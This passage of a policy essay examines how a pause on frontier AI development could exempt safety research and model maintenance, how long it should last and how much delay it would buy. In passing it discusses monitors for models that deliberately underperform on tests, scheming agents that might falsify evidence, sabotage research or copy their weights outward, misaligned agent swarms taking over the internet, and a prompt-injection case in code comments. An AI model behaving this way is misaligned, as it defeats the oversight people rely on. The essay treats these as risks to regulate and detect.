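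The third project is a monitor, an AI system that watches another for misuse or misbehavior. A small classifier that flags requests for help with cyberattacks is clearly safety work. Larsen and Dean put such classifiers in their own category, and in their example of a company that has slowed down, the classifiers' share of compute rises from 4% to 11%.

A more ambitious monitor is harder to classify as exempt or restricted. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research group Transluce for a model that could answer questions such as whether another model deliberately does badly on tests. Transluce would train it on many experiments on the other model, then use reinforcement learning on oversight tasks with verified answers, and finally fine-tune it to answer questions in plain language. Developers train commercial models in similar stages, and Steinhardt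 hopes the published plan will help others learn how to train new kinds of AI systems. A regulator could exempt the use of such a monitor but review its training separately and limit the compute used for it.

### Ways to draw the line

A list of permitted topics would be the simplest rule. Companies would know in advance what they could do, and inspectors would need little expertise. But "alignment" would have to be on the list, so the instruction-following project would qualify. A list would also go out of date. For example, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year the team has moved toward work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as investigating why models misbehave.

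Case-by-case approval could separate the useful parts of a project from the risky ones, but the company knows far more about its research than the reviewer does and has a reason to describe mixed work as safety work. Larsen and Dean would leave less room for argument by counting any job that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. AI systems and people would jointly classify the jobs. The company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 exempt projects, chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

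With 30 independent draws, a mislabeled project that used 10% of the exempt compute would have a 96% chance of appearing in the sample. One that used 1% would have a 26% chance of appearing in a single report, but a 98% chance of appearing at least once if it continued for six months with reports every two weeks. Readers would still have to recognize the mislabeling from the company's own descriptions, so an auditor should check the sampled projects against the code and data.

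Auditors could also confirm that a project's compute went to safety research, then estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its best models. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious alternative to its publication rule. The government would adjust the required amount of safety compute based on that estimate. It could also subtract the gain from the company's research allowance. For example, if 20 units of safety work produced as much capability as 4 units of ordinary research, the company would lose 4 units of its allowance. This would treat mixed projects more fairly than a yes-or-no decision, but the estimate could be badly wrong for a method whose commercial value becomes clear only later.

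| Rule | Instruction-following | Interpretability tool | Large oversight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of topics | Exempt as alignment | Exempt | Exempt as monitoring |
| Case-by-case approval | Probably refused | Probably approved | Approved with limits on compute |
| Estimated capability gain | Large charge | Small charge | Uncertain charge |
| Compulsory publication | Exempt, but competitors get the method | Exempt | Exempt, but competitors get the method |

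If none of these rules works well enough, a government could drop the exemption. Westover and Sheffield exempt "narrow safety activities" partly so that companies can use spare compute to improve safety, but they accept that removing this category might make the rule easier to apply. Without the exemption, safety teams would have to compete with capabilities teams for a capped allowance and would probably lose some of their compute.

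### The pause on gain-of-function research

The closest precedent is the US pause on funding certain gain-of-function studies, which are experiments that give a virus new or stronger abilities. In 2014, accidents at government laboratories revived the dispute over the 2011 bird flu papers. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and one of the agency's laboratories had contaminated a mild flu sample with a deadly strain.

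On October 17, 2014, the White House halted new federal funding for work reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. It asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever paid for it. They could keep studying natural viruses unless they expected the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy.

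A researcher who wanted an exception had to apply to the funding agency, whose head could grant one only if the work was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. Requests came quickly, because the pause also covered research meant to protect people. The MERS virus does not readily infect ordinary mice, so scientists were adapting it to mice to test vaccines and drugs. The adapted virus was more harmful to a mammal, which brought the work under the pause.

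By December, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had let several of these projects resume. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the agency exempted 10 of them over three years, five on influenza and five on MERS. When nearly half of the affected projects need an exception, the definition is probably too broad, though the exceptions let useful work continue.

Researchers could also avoid the pause by persuading NIH that it did not apply to their work. A team at the University of North Carolina was combining part of a bat coronavirus with a SARS virus adapted to mice. NIH let the work continue during its review, then decided that the pause did not cover it. In 2015, the team reported that the hybrid could infect human airway cells and made mice ill. The researchers wrote that they had not expected the combination to make the virus more harmful, which shows that a rule is weak when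 it depends on predicting an experiment's result.

In 2016, NIH questioned planned work on bat coronaviruses by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance and its partners in Wuhan, China. EcoHealth argued that the pause did not apply, and offered to stop and notify the agency if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH accepted. In a later experiment, mice infected with a hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. A government inspector general concluded in 2023 that NIH had not monitored the work effectively. (NIH says the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic.)

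The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after more than three years, and replaced it with a special review of the riskiest projects. In 2019, the journal *Science* reported that officials had approved two bird flu projects under this review without announcing the decisions or naming the reviewers.

An AI regulator could copy the warning threshold in the EcoHealth agreement but should have somebody other than the developer measure the results. It could, for instance, exempt a safety project as long as the model's score on AI research tasks does not rise by more than a set amount. The urgency test would fit poorly because much alignment research is meant for systems that do not exist yet.

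### Compulsory publication

The AI Futures Project's publication rule tries to avoid having to separate safety research from capabilities research. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment researcher, inspired the idea. It would work as follows:

1. The government requires each company to spend about 5% of its compute on safety research or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. The share is small enough to be tolerable even if all of it ends up advancing capabilities.
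2. The company publishes the results of everything it runs on this compute. It also publishes the code, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's design.
3. Researchers who want to withhold more appeal to an outside auditor, who has access to the full records. The auditor can approve further redactions but must make sure that any progress in capabilities is published.
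4. The government adjusts the rules until the work produces safety progress without much capabilities progress. It then raises the minimum, for example to 25%.

Because competitors would share in any capabilities gains, inspectors would mainly have to check whether the company had published the work, which is easier than judging what the work was for.

The group says the main drawback is that publication could make the research less useful. A company might keep its production code and best algorithms out of safety experiments to prevent leaks. Its researchers would then study a simplified or outdated system, and their findings might not apply to the models the company uses. Redactions reduce this problem but bring back some of the difficult judgments the rule was meant to avoid.

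A publication requirement would also discourage some companies less than others. If developers with more compute benefit more from better algorithms, the company with the most compute could publish a method and still gain more from it than its competitors. A company could also use a result for months before publishing it, so the rule would need a publication deadline. Foreign developers would get the results too, so the AI Futures Project would require only safety research to be public while the United States paces AI development alone, and would consider publishing all AI research only under an international agreement.

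The trial at 5% matters because nobody knows how much the published work would help capabilities. In Gan's economic model, fixing the share of compute for safety before knowing how well safety methods work does little harm, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. The AI Futures Project would test a minimum share of 5 to 20% before any pause, partly to work out the details of publication and partly because it expects the safety research to be useful in its own right.

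### Should safety researchers get the newest models?

Safety researchers both study models and use them as research assistants. The case for access to new models is stronger when researchers are studying them, because new models can have problems that older ones lack. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A team with only the older models could miss or underestimate such changes.

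Using the newest model as an assistant is riskier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use models internally, considers the possibility that a company could unknowingly hand safety researchers' work to a scheming AI system (one that secretly pursues its own goals). Such a system could falsify the evidence meant to expose it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) also warns that agents used inside a company could try to sabotage AI research or copy their own weights to outside computers.

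A safety team without research agents might accomplish much less during a pause of fixed length, since Anthropic's models far outperformed two human researchers on the open safety problem that IFP describes. However, a company that built a system for automated safety research could switch it to capabilities research when the pause ended.

A reasonable compromise would be to let safety teams study the newest models in a closed environment while older, better-understood models do most of the research. An older model could also be misaligned, but researchers would have had more time to find out. The AI Futures Project suggests another way to limit abuse of the exemption, by allowing safety research only within the compute set aside for published work. A team could not get access to a restricted model just by calling its project safety research.

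### Safety research without stronger models

An exemption's value depends partly on whether researchers can learn enough from existing models. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology in bacteria, since those models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Current models can do both, and recent incidents have given researchers real misbehavior to investigate.

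The interpretability work on Claude Opus 4.6 supports his view, because researchers learned something important about a finished model without building a stronger one. Plenty of work also remains on monitoring, security and tests for deception, and much of it would be useful even if later models behaved differently.

But Amodei's comparison also supports the opposite conclusion. If the models of 2023 were too weak to reveal the problems of 2026, today's models may be too weak to reveal the problems of superhuman ones. Experiments on current models would then be a poor substitute for experiments on those later models, and a long pause would bring diminishing returns. Some researchers therefore expect much of the most valuable safety work to happen in the short period after a company trains a dangerous model and before it deploys it.

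Lifland expects alignment to take many years even with help from AI, and thinks developers should not build systems that could threaten human survival until they know how to make them safe. On this view, researchers who lack stronger models to study have reason to rely more on theory and on careful work with weaker models.

Current models probably offer enough material for a pause of a year or two. Amodei's optimism has less support for a longer pause, because nobody can test today whether methods developed on these models will work on much stronger ones. A series of limits like those Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed might help, since developers would stop at each level until their safety work caught up. During each stop, safety researchers could study a somewhat stronger model and check whether their earlier methods still worked before anyone trained the next one. On behalf of Anthropic,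 Kaplan (2026) supports shared measures of progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but he sees drawbacks in basing the limits on how well a model predicts text.

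## Running, patching and fine-tuning models already in use

None of the pauses described so far would switch off models that customers already use. The 100% rule would give customers every working chip, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let data centers keep running old models. People and businesses depend on these models, and a pause is aimed at stronger ones. *Beware delaying public deployment* cites the 2026 export controls that delayed the release of Claude Fable, but those were a different kind of measure.

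A model in use still needs maintenance. *The Freeze Paradox* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), a talk by two Netflix employees, describes the problems caused by freezing all software changes in response to failures. Bugs remain, security patches are delayed, and the backlog of changes reaches users all at once when the freeze ends. A research pause would therefore need a maintenance exemption, which developers could also use to keep improving their models.

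### What maintenance involves

Most bug fixes don't change a model's weights. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse. At its peak, one of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Repairing such faults restores lost performance, so a regulator should compare the repaired model's performance with its normal level. Comparing it with the faulty version would make the repair look like a new improvement.

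To stop a new kind of misuse, a developer can add a separate filter, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, or train the model to refuse, which changes them. Neither normally makes the model more capable. But making a model refuse less can raise its test scores even if it has learned nothing, because it will correctly answer some security questions it used to decline.

A model's knowledge also goes out of date. After a year's pause, it might recommend software with security holes that became public after it was trained. Giving it a search engine solves much of this problem without changing its weights. Further training on recent documents changes the weights, and if those documents include new code and AI papers, the model could become a better AI researcher. A maintenance rule could allow search and restrict this training.

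Engineers make models cheaper to serve by improving the software or by rounding the weights to shorter numbers. Rounding changes the weights and usually makes the model slightly less accurate. Training a smaller model to imitate the original, by contrast, produces a new model. Cheaper serving lets the same chips run more copies of a model, though it doesn't improve any single answer. Existing models can help with this work. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found a scheduling method that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

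Customers often fine-tune a model for their own work, which changes its weights or adds a small set of new ones. This usually brings only narrow gains. The larger risk is that a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's behalf, or that the developer merges many customers' improvements into its main model. A law could forbid both and limit the compute each customer may use.

Inspecting the training data would not be enough to catch side effects. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tried to predict the unintended changes that fine-tuning would cause, and simple checks of the data's words and meaning detected none of them. The paper's own method detected the changes, using roughly a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning, but could badly underestimate them. In one test, it predicted that a behavior would appear 23.2% of the time, but the behavior appeared 63.4% of the time after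 training.

Replacing a faulty version with an earlier one should be the easiest change to permit, because it adds no capability. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering, and restored an earlier version. An older version may lack recent security fixes, so developers would need to keep a patched one ready.

### Where to draw the line

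EU law already treats a high-risk AI system as legally different after an update that counts as a "substantial modification". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that this is a change the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the purpose of general-purpose models and agents can be hard to define.

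According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Freshfields explains that if the company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

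A pause could not copy this test, because it applies only to outside companies, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Further training by the original developer never creates a new model under the guidelines, so a pause that used the same test would let the companies it is meant to restrain keep training indefinitely.

An allowance of a third would also be far too large. DeepSeek reported that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, took less than 4% as much chip time as training the model it started from. That was enough to raise its score on a difficult mathematics competition from 16% to more than 70%. A FLOP allowance for maintenance would have to be much smaller and apply to the combined total of all updates to a model.

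A ceiling on measured capability would directly limit the result of a modification. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider measuring a change by comparing the models' overall capability profiles or their individual answers, or by using the compute and data behind the change as a proxy. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that a total score misses. For example, a model's total score stays the same if an update lets it solve 300 new tasks but makes it fail 300 that it solved before.

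Regulators could instead publish a list of permitted changes. The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes and how it will test them and, once the agency approves the plan, make those changes without a new application. Scher and colleagues propose that their treaty's technical body approve a set of small changes to a training run in advance, with the developer reporting each one it makes. The lightest rule would let developers make any change they considered maintenance, provided they notified an auditor who could examine it later.

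### A security patch that improves coding

Suppose attackers discover that instructions hidden in a code comment can make a model reveal passwords. The model has 100 billion active parameters. Its developer fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens. Half are examples of the attack, and half are ordinary programming tasks, included to keep the model from becoming too cautious to be useful. By the usual formula, this takes 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The attack's success rate falls from 30% to 2%, but the model's coding score also rises from 62% to 65%.

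| Rule | Decision | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance of 10²² FLOP a year | Allowed, using 12% of the allowance | Ignores the coding gain |
| At most 1 point above the score when the pause began | Refused | Leaves customers exposed to the attack |
| List of permitted changes | Allowed as a security patch | A developer could add a security fix to almost any training run |
| Notification and later audit | Allowed immediately | Customers may rely on the patch before the auditor objects |

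It can also be hard to tell whether a model has exceeded the ceiling. On a test with 500 tasks, a score of 62% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a three-point rise could be chance. With 5,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points. A regulator would therefore need large tests, preferably private ones.

An auditor could check whether the patch needed the programming tasks that improved the model's coding by having the developer train another copy on the attack examples alone. If that copy resisted the attack equally well and remained useful, the developer would have to switch to it. If the programming tasks proved necessary, the auditor could let customers use the patched model, but not for AI research. That would protect users and prevent most of the coding gain from speeding up AI research, as long as the restriction also covered other AI companies that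 bought access.

The rules would probably work best together. A short list and a small FLOP allowance would let routine patches go ahead quickly, while audits and periodic capability tests would catch developers that abused them.

### Improvements that leave the weights unchanged

Deployed models could keep becoming more capable without further training. The gains vary greatly in size, and most measurements cover a single benchmark, so simply adding them up would not reliably forecast progress during a pause.

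Better software around a model can greatly improve its performance. Researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia reported in May 2025 that their Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, had raised its score on a set of real software problems from 20% to 50% without any change to its underlying language model. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40% without tools and 53% with tools such as web search on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

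Tools cannot make up for every weakness in the model. On OpenAI's BrowseComp, a 2025 test of finding obscure facts online, access to a browser raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.6% to 1.9%. Progress from tools would probably continue during a pause but slow as engineers approached the limits of a fixed model. A government could stop developers from using AI to improve their agent software, but it could hardly stop every customer from writing a better program around a model. It could test models with the best available tools every few months and tighten other limits if scores rose too far.

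A developer can also use more computation on each answer. At its release in May 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7% of the problems on a standard programming benchmark, and 80.2% when it made several attempts in parallel and a selection system chose the best. Scher and colleagues worried in 2025 that this kind of progress would weaken limits on training.

The effect could be strongest just after a pause starts, because any rule that moves chips from research to customers increases the computation available for answers. In the earlier example of a compute cap, the 100% rule raises the compute for customers from 25 units to 93. If demand stayed the same, each answer could use almost four times as much. Further gains would be harder, since each improvement tends to need several times more computation than the last. Customers could easily evade a limit per request by sending the same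 question repeatedly and choosing among the answers.

Memory is harder to classify. Many agents keep notes that they can consult later, without any change to their weights. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that a memory tool, combined with automatic removal of old material from the model's working context, improved results on an internal search test by 39%. Removal alone improved them by 29%, so memory accounted for the smaller part of the gain. An agent that kept useful notes on a company's work would continue to improve at that work during a pause.

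A system that learns by updating its weights is easier to classify. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that such learning changes the system in ways the original assessment did not cover, and that providers need to document whether a system keeps learning and how human oversight affects that learning. Under the MIRI draft, every such update would count as post-training. A pause could forbid these updates but let each customer's agent keep its own notes. It should also stop developers from pooling notes across customers, because lessons from millions of users could substitute for training.

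Customer logs improve a model's capability only when someone trains on them, but they can then be very useful. In September 2025, the developers of the code editor Cursor reported that they had trained its autocomplete model on users' reactions to its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. The GPT-4o update that flattered users shows the risk of training on such data, since OpenAI had given users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more weight when training it.

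A ban on training with customer data, which the AI Futures Project favors, would stop these gains during the pause. But the logs would keep accumulating, and developers could use them all in the first training run afterward. A law could require developers to delete ordinary conversations after a short period. Developers would still need records of attacks to train misuse filters, so the law should exempt those records from deletion but forbid their use in training the main model.

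### How small updates become a new model

If a developer released a patch every week and each one added 0.4 points to the model's coding score, a rule that allowed a one-point gain over the previous version would permit every patch. Testing each patch against the previous version would not reveal the trend either, because a comparison on 5,000 tasks has a standard error of about one point. After six months, the score would be more than 10 points higher, and the developer would have a substantially better model without having announced a new one.

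The remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model from the day the pause begins and compare every later version with it. An increase of 0.4 points a week would then be clear within about two months. Waiting periods need a fixed baseline for the same reason.

A pause would also require a running total of the compute used to train each model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a proposal for secure processors that attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result of training. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the random numbers from which training started and add up all the computation used to produce a set of weights, so a developer could not hide the size of a run by splitting it into small pieces. This hardware does not yet exist, so for now auditors would have to rely on the developer's records of which version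 each patch started from and how much computation it used.

Those records should include checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) contains a sample audit report on a model that gave medical advice. Fine-tuning had cut the rate at which it recommended urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Restoring one layer's earlier activity brought the rate back up to 22.6%, so the report linked part of the change to that layer. But nobody had analyzed the checkpoints from the middle of training, so the report could not establish when the problem began.

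Auditors may also be able to question the updated model. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on that researchers train to make fine-tuned models report what they have learned. In one experiment, the ability to report carried over to two models that had never disclosed their hidden behaviors when asked directly. The add-on could help an auditor find a change that the developer left out of its notice. It is less suited to detecting a gradual rise in skill, which would still require tests against the frozen copy.

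### Emergency releases

Some patches cannot wait for an audit. If criminals were using a flaw in a widely used model to steal data, customers would need protection within hours. Normal testing takes far longer. METR, for example, received GPT-5 four weeks before its 2025 release, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

A developer should first try measures that need no new model, such as blocking the attack with a filter, suspending the affected feature or restoring an older version. If these fail, it could ask the auditor for an early release under annawang's emergency procedure. That proposal does not set a deadline for a public body to confirm or revoke the decision. A few days would be reasonable for a model that thousands of companies might install at once.

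The approval should also specify who may use the model and for what. Companies under attack might need a patched model that finds and repairs security flaws, but its developer would have no emergency reason to use it to design a successor. When the approval expired, the developer would have to withdraw the model or put it through normal testing. Withdrawing it could expose customers to the same attack again, so testing should start on the day of release.

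A limit on the size of patches could block the most thorough repairs. A plan on Anthropic's alignment blog suggests that researchers who see signs of misalignment in a model should undo its fine-tuning as far back as necessary and try again. The repaired model might differ greatly from the old one even if it was no more capable. Suppose the developer discards 5 × 10²² FLOP of fine-tuning and replaces it with the same amount. The new weights would result from the same amount of computation as the old ones, so there would be no increase under a rule based on receipts.

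That accounting would also let a developer repeat the process 20 times and keep the most capable result. An emergency rule should limit the number of attempts, or count discarded attempts toward the allowance after the first few. It should also require the developer to choose the result that best fixes the fault, and the capability ceiling should still apply.

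## How long a pause would last and how much delay it would buy

A six-month pause order might delay dangerous capabilities by less than six months. In the AI Futures Project's simulation, Anthropic's six-week training delay gained only days. Proposals for a pause often give only its length or only the delay it would gain, which makes them hard to compare.

### Proposed lengths

The best-known proposal is from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, but no major developer stopped.

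Few people defended the six-month figure for long. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of an online debate later that year, reported that no participant would argue for it, though many had signed the letter as a compromise. One objection was that companies needed more than six months to prepare their next large run anyway. That objection is less convincing now, because Anthropic's six-week delay postponed a run planned for November.

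Other proposals would end the pause once a goal is met. The AI Futures Project's full pause would end once milder rules were ready. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, wanted a pause to last until governments had set up an agency to review frontier models.

Amodei hopes to gain an "extra year or two" of delay by pacing, without a pause. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, because China would catch up in roughly that time. It thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. The longer delay is closer to what Lifland thinks alignment needs.

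### Catching up after a pause

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what follows a pause. In one, developers quickly catch up to where they would have been without it. In the other, they resume at their old speed from where they stopped, so a one-year pause delays every later capability by a year. The actual delay would probably fall between the two, depending on how much chips, methods and data improve during the pause.

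Chips are the easiest of these to measure. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total stock grew 2.6-fold in one year. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock's average growth since 2022 is higher, at about 3.3-fold a year.

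Suppose a developer's computing power grows 2.5-fold during a 12-month pause, and its last training run before the pause took three months. As soon as the pause ended, the developer could start a run 2.5 times as large that would also take three months, or repeat the old one in about five weeks.

Better algorithms would add to this. If algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, as assumed earlier, effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold.

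| | Methods stop improving | Methods improve as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Gain from better methods | None | 3-fold |
| Effective compute of the first new run, compared with the last one | 2.5 times | 7.5 times |
| Share of a normal year's progress recovered | 45% | 100% |
| Lasting delay | About 6.5 months | None |

The 45% is log 2.5 ÷ log 7.5, because equal steps in progress correspond to equal multiples of effective compute. The first column describes a full pause that developers obey. The second is closer to a ban on large training runs that allows small experiments. Under such a ban, capabilities due during the pause still arrive late, but the developer returns to its old path when its first run finishes, three months after the pause ends. A capability expected two years after the pause began would therefore arrive on time.

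After a pause, a developer could also catch up faster by devoting more of its compute to its first new training run. According to felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, final training runs use only about 10% of research compute, so a company could double that share for one model. Even if methods had not improved, this run would have five times the effective compute of the last one and recover about 80% of the year's progress. The company would then have less compute for the experiments needed to develop the following model.

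Developers would still be unlikely to make up all the lost time after a pause. AI Impacts points out that developers learn from each increase in scale, so a very large training run goes better if they did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. A paused company would also have less revenue, investment, talented staff and useful data, because new models help bring these in.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also gives reason to expect a lasting delay. It models the length of tasks that AI can complete and assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which need chips. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length, so a length that doubled every six months would take a year to double. But the paper's assumption rules out a runaway in which AI improves its own software without more chips, and preventing such a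 runaway is one of the main reasons for a pause.

### Halting the growth of computing power

A government could prevent much of the catch-up by stopping developers from adding chips. Research would continue on the chips they already had. The AI Futures Project's simulation gives very different results depending on when growth stops. These runs use Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates for the model's parameters:

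| Growth in compute stops | Automated Coder arrives | Further time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

A halt in 2027 would delay the Automated Coder by about nine years, compared with about one year for a halt in 2029. A halt takes away only future chips, so research would slow gradually rather than immediately. By 2029, developers would have two more years' worth of chips and would be only about 1.2 years from the milestone, which leaves little time for the halt to slow them down.

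Under the model's assumptions, ten times as much compute for experiments raises research effort 2.5-fold, while a hundred times as much coding labor raises it only two- or threefold. Growth in compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. If that compute stops growing, software progress gradually falls toward 30% of its normal speed, averaging about 50% over the first dozen years. If software and training compute each normally contribute half of overall progress, and training compute also stops growing, overall progress runs at about a quarter of its normal speed. That roughly matches the simulation, in which three years of work take twelve.

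Kokotajlo's default date of 2030 for the Automated Coder now looks too late, because Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone, in 2027. A halt in January 2027 would therefore probably have an effect closer to that of the 2029 halt in the table, and would delay the Automated Coder only a little. It could still be worthwhile, since even the 2029 halt postpones superintelligence by nearly four years.

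### Pausing early or late

felipecalerof uses the term "critical window" for the period shortly before capabilities become dangerous, when preparation helps most because researchers can study models that resemble the dangerous ones. Suppose the window would normally run from month 24 to month 36. A six-month pause today would at best move it to months 30 to 42, so it would still last a year. If developers were catching up as they passed through it, it would be shorter than a year. Halving the speed of progress throughout the window would stretch it to two years.

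In the 2023 debate, some participants favored a "surgical" pause just before dangerous AI arrives, lasting as long as the lead over rivals allows. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that nobody may know when that moment is or how long the lead is. A pause that comes too early also stops researchers from finding out where the danger begins. felipecalerof would slow development as that moment approaches, perhaps pause there, and then let capabilities rise slowly.

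The AI Futures Project warns that a government that waits for the best moment to pause might change its mind, or might agree that AI had reached the Automated Coder stage only after AI had passed more dangerous milestones. Late agreement is a realistic worry, given the arguments over whether Anthropic has crossed its research threshold. Acting early would also give regulators practice and set a precedent.

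In August, members of the group were confident that strict pacing should begin by roughly the Automated Coder stage, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some thought starting at once was clearly good, while others were neutral or only slightly in favor. By December, Lifland was arguing on the group's behalf for a pause as soon as possible.

That change makes sense if the critical window is close. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could use a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet. If he is right, the danger could arrive between March and September 2027, so a government that has not yet passed a law has little time to wait for a better moment.

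### Could resuming later be worse?

Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a "blunder". He would rather control the speed of development, first with limits on resources, then with safety requirements, and finally with limits on how much progress developers may make at a time.

*Press Play To Continue*, an earlier essay, gives his fuller argument. He described present conditions as fairly favorable because several companies are competing, democracies control the chip supply chain, and there are few unused chips that could set off a sudden jump. He argued that a pause would put these advantages at risk. He also expected that any politically feasible pause would bind only one country and leave out important parts, such as export controls and limits on AI use inside companies.

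*contra leicht on ai pauses* argues that a pause gives time to improve conditions, whereas Leicht treats it as drawing new ones at random. It adds that competition among several companies encourages them to race, and that who wins matters little if the race ends in extinction. It considers a stockpile of chips a minor problem compared with the acceleration that will come when AI research no longer needs people.

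Leicht conceded that his comparison with a random draw was not well developed. But he expects a pause to damage AI companies' finances and scatter some of their chips, while people who now know that advanced AI is possible look for other ways to build it. A different method might need fewer chips, which would make democracies' control of the supply chain matter less, and the United States might not find it first.

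The objection is strongest against a short pause by one country with no plan for what comes next. It is weaker if the government uses the time to negotiate or build an inspection system. Leicht's view of present conditions has also become harder to defend, because he wrote in November that AI is already moving too fast for institutions to keep up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States' ninefold compute advantage over China would let it slow down without weakening its position much, though this argument applies more readily to pacing than to a full stop.

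### End dates, renewal and open-ended orders

A fixed end date limits what a company can lose by obeying. The company can keep its research staff, tell investors when work will resume and decide that breaking the law is not worth the risk. But it also knows when to have its data, designs and chips ready for a large training run. The pause also ends on that date even if safety work is unfinished.

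Under a renewable order, the government would decide every few months whether to continue. Companies could not time a sprint so precisely and would have some reason to show progress on safety, but they would also lobby before each decision. The default matters a great deal, because legislative deadlock would end an order that lapses without a vote but prolong one that continues until repealed.

An open-ended order gives companies no end date to prepare for, but it makes the cost of obeying hard to predict, which would give them more reason to challenge it in court, move abroad or cheat. felipecalerof adds that breaking a ceiling becomes cheaper and more rewarding as chips and methods improve. At the growth rates in the earlier example, after three years a company could start a run about 16 times as large as its last legal one. If methods had also kept improving, the new run's effective compute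 would be more than 400 times as high.

Such an order could also outlast its purpose. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, cited temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. The American pause on gain-of-function research, which had no fixed end date, lasted more than three years. Manheim, however, doubted a policy would survive once people agreed it was irrelevant. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, expected lifting one to become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research. She also thought pressure from countries catching up would make a gradual exit difficult.

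A pause could end suddenly under any of these arrangements. AI Impacts lists possible causes, including a court ruling, a change of government policy and alarm at a foreign advance. It recommends planning what comes after a limit, and suggests that raising the limit gradually may be better than letting it expire.

A workable order might last a year, require a public decision to renew it, and include a schedule for ending it. For example, after a 12-month pause, developers could start with the amount of research compute they had before it, and the limit could rise by 25% a month. If the computing capacity they owned kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the limit would catch up with it in a little over six months. At 15% a month, catching up would take more than 14 months, so companies would probably regard the schedule as a second pause.

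## The legal order: who is covered, on what authority, with what penalties

A schedule for ending a pause has little effect without a legal order that specifies which companies must stop and gives someone the power to enforce it. No US law clearly gives an official the power to stop research inside an AI company. The government came closest to doing so in June 2026, when it used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market for about two and a half weeks.

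### Which companies the order would bind

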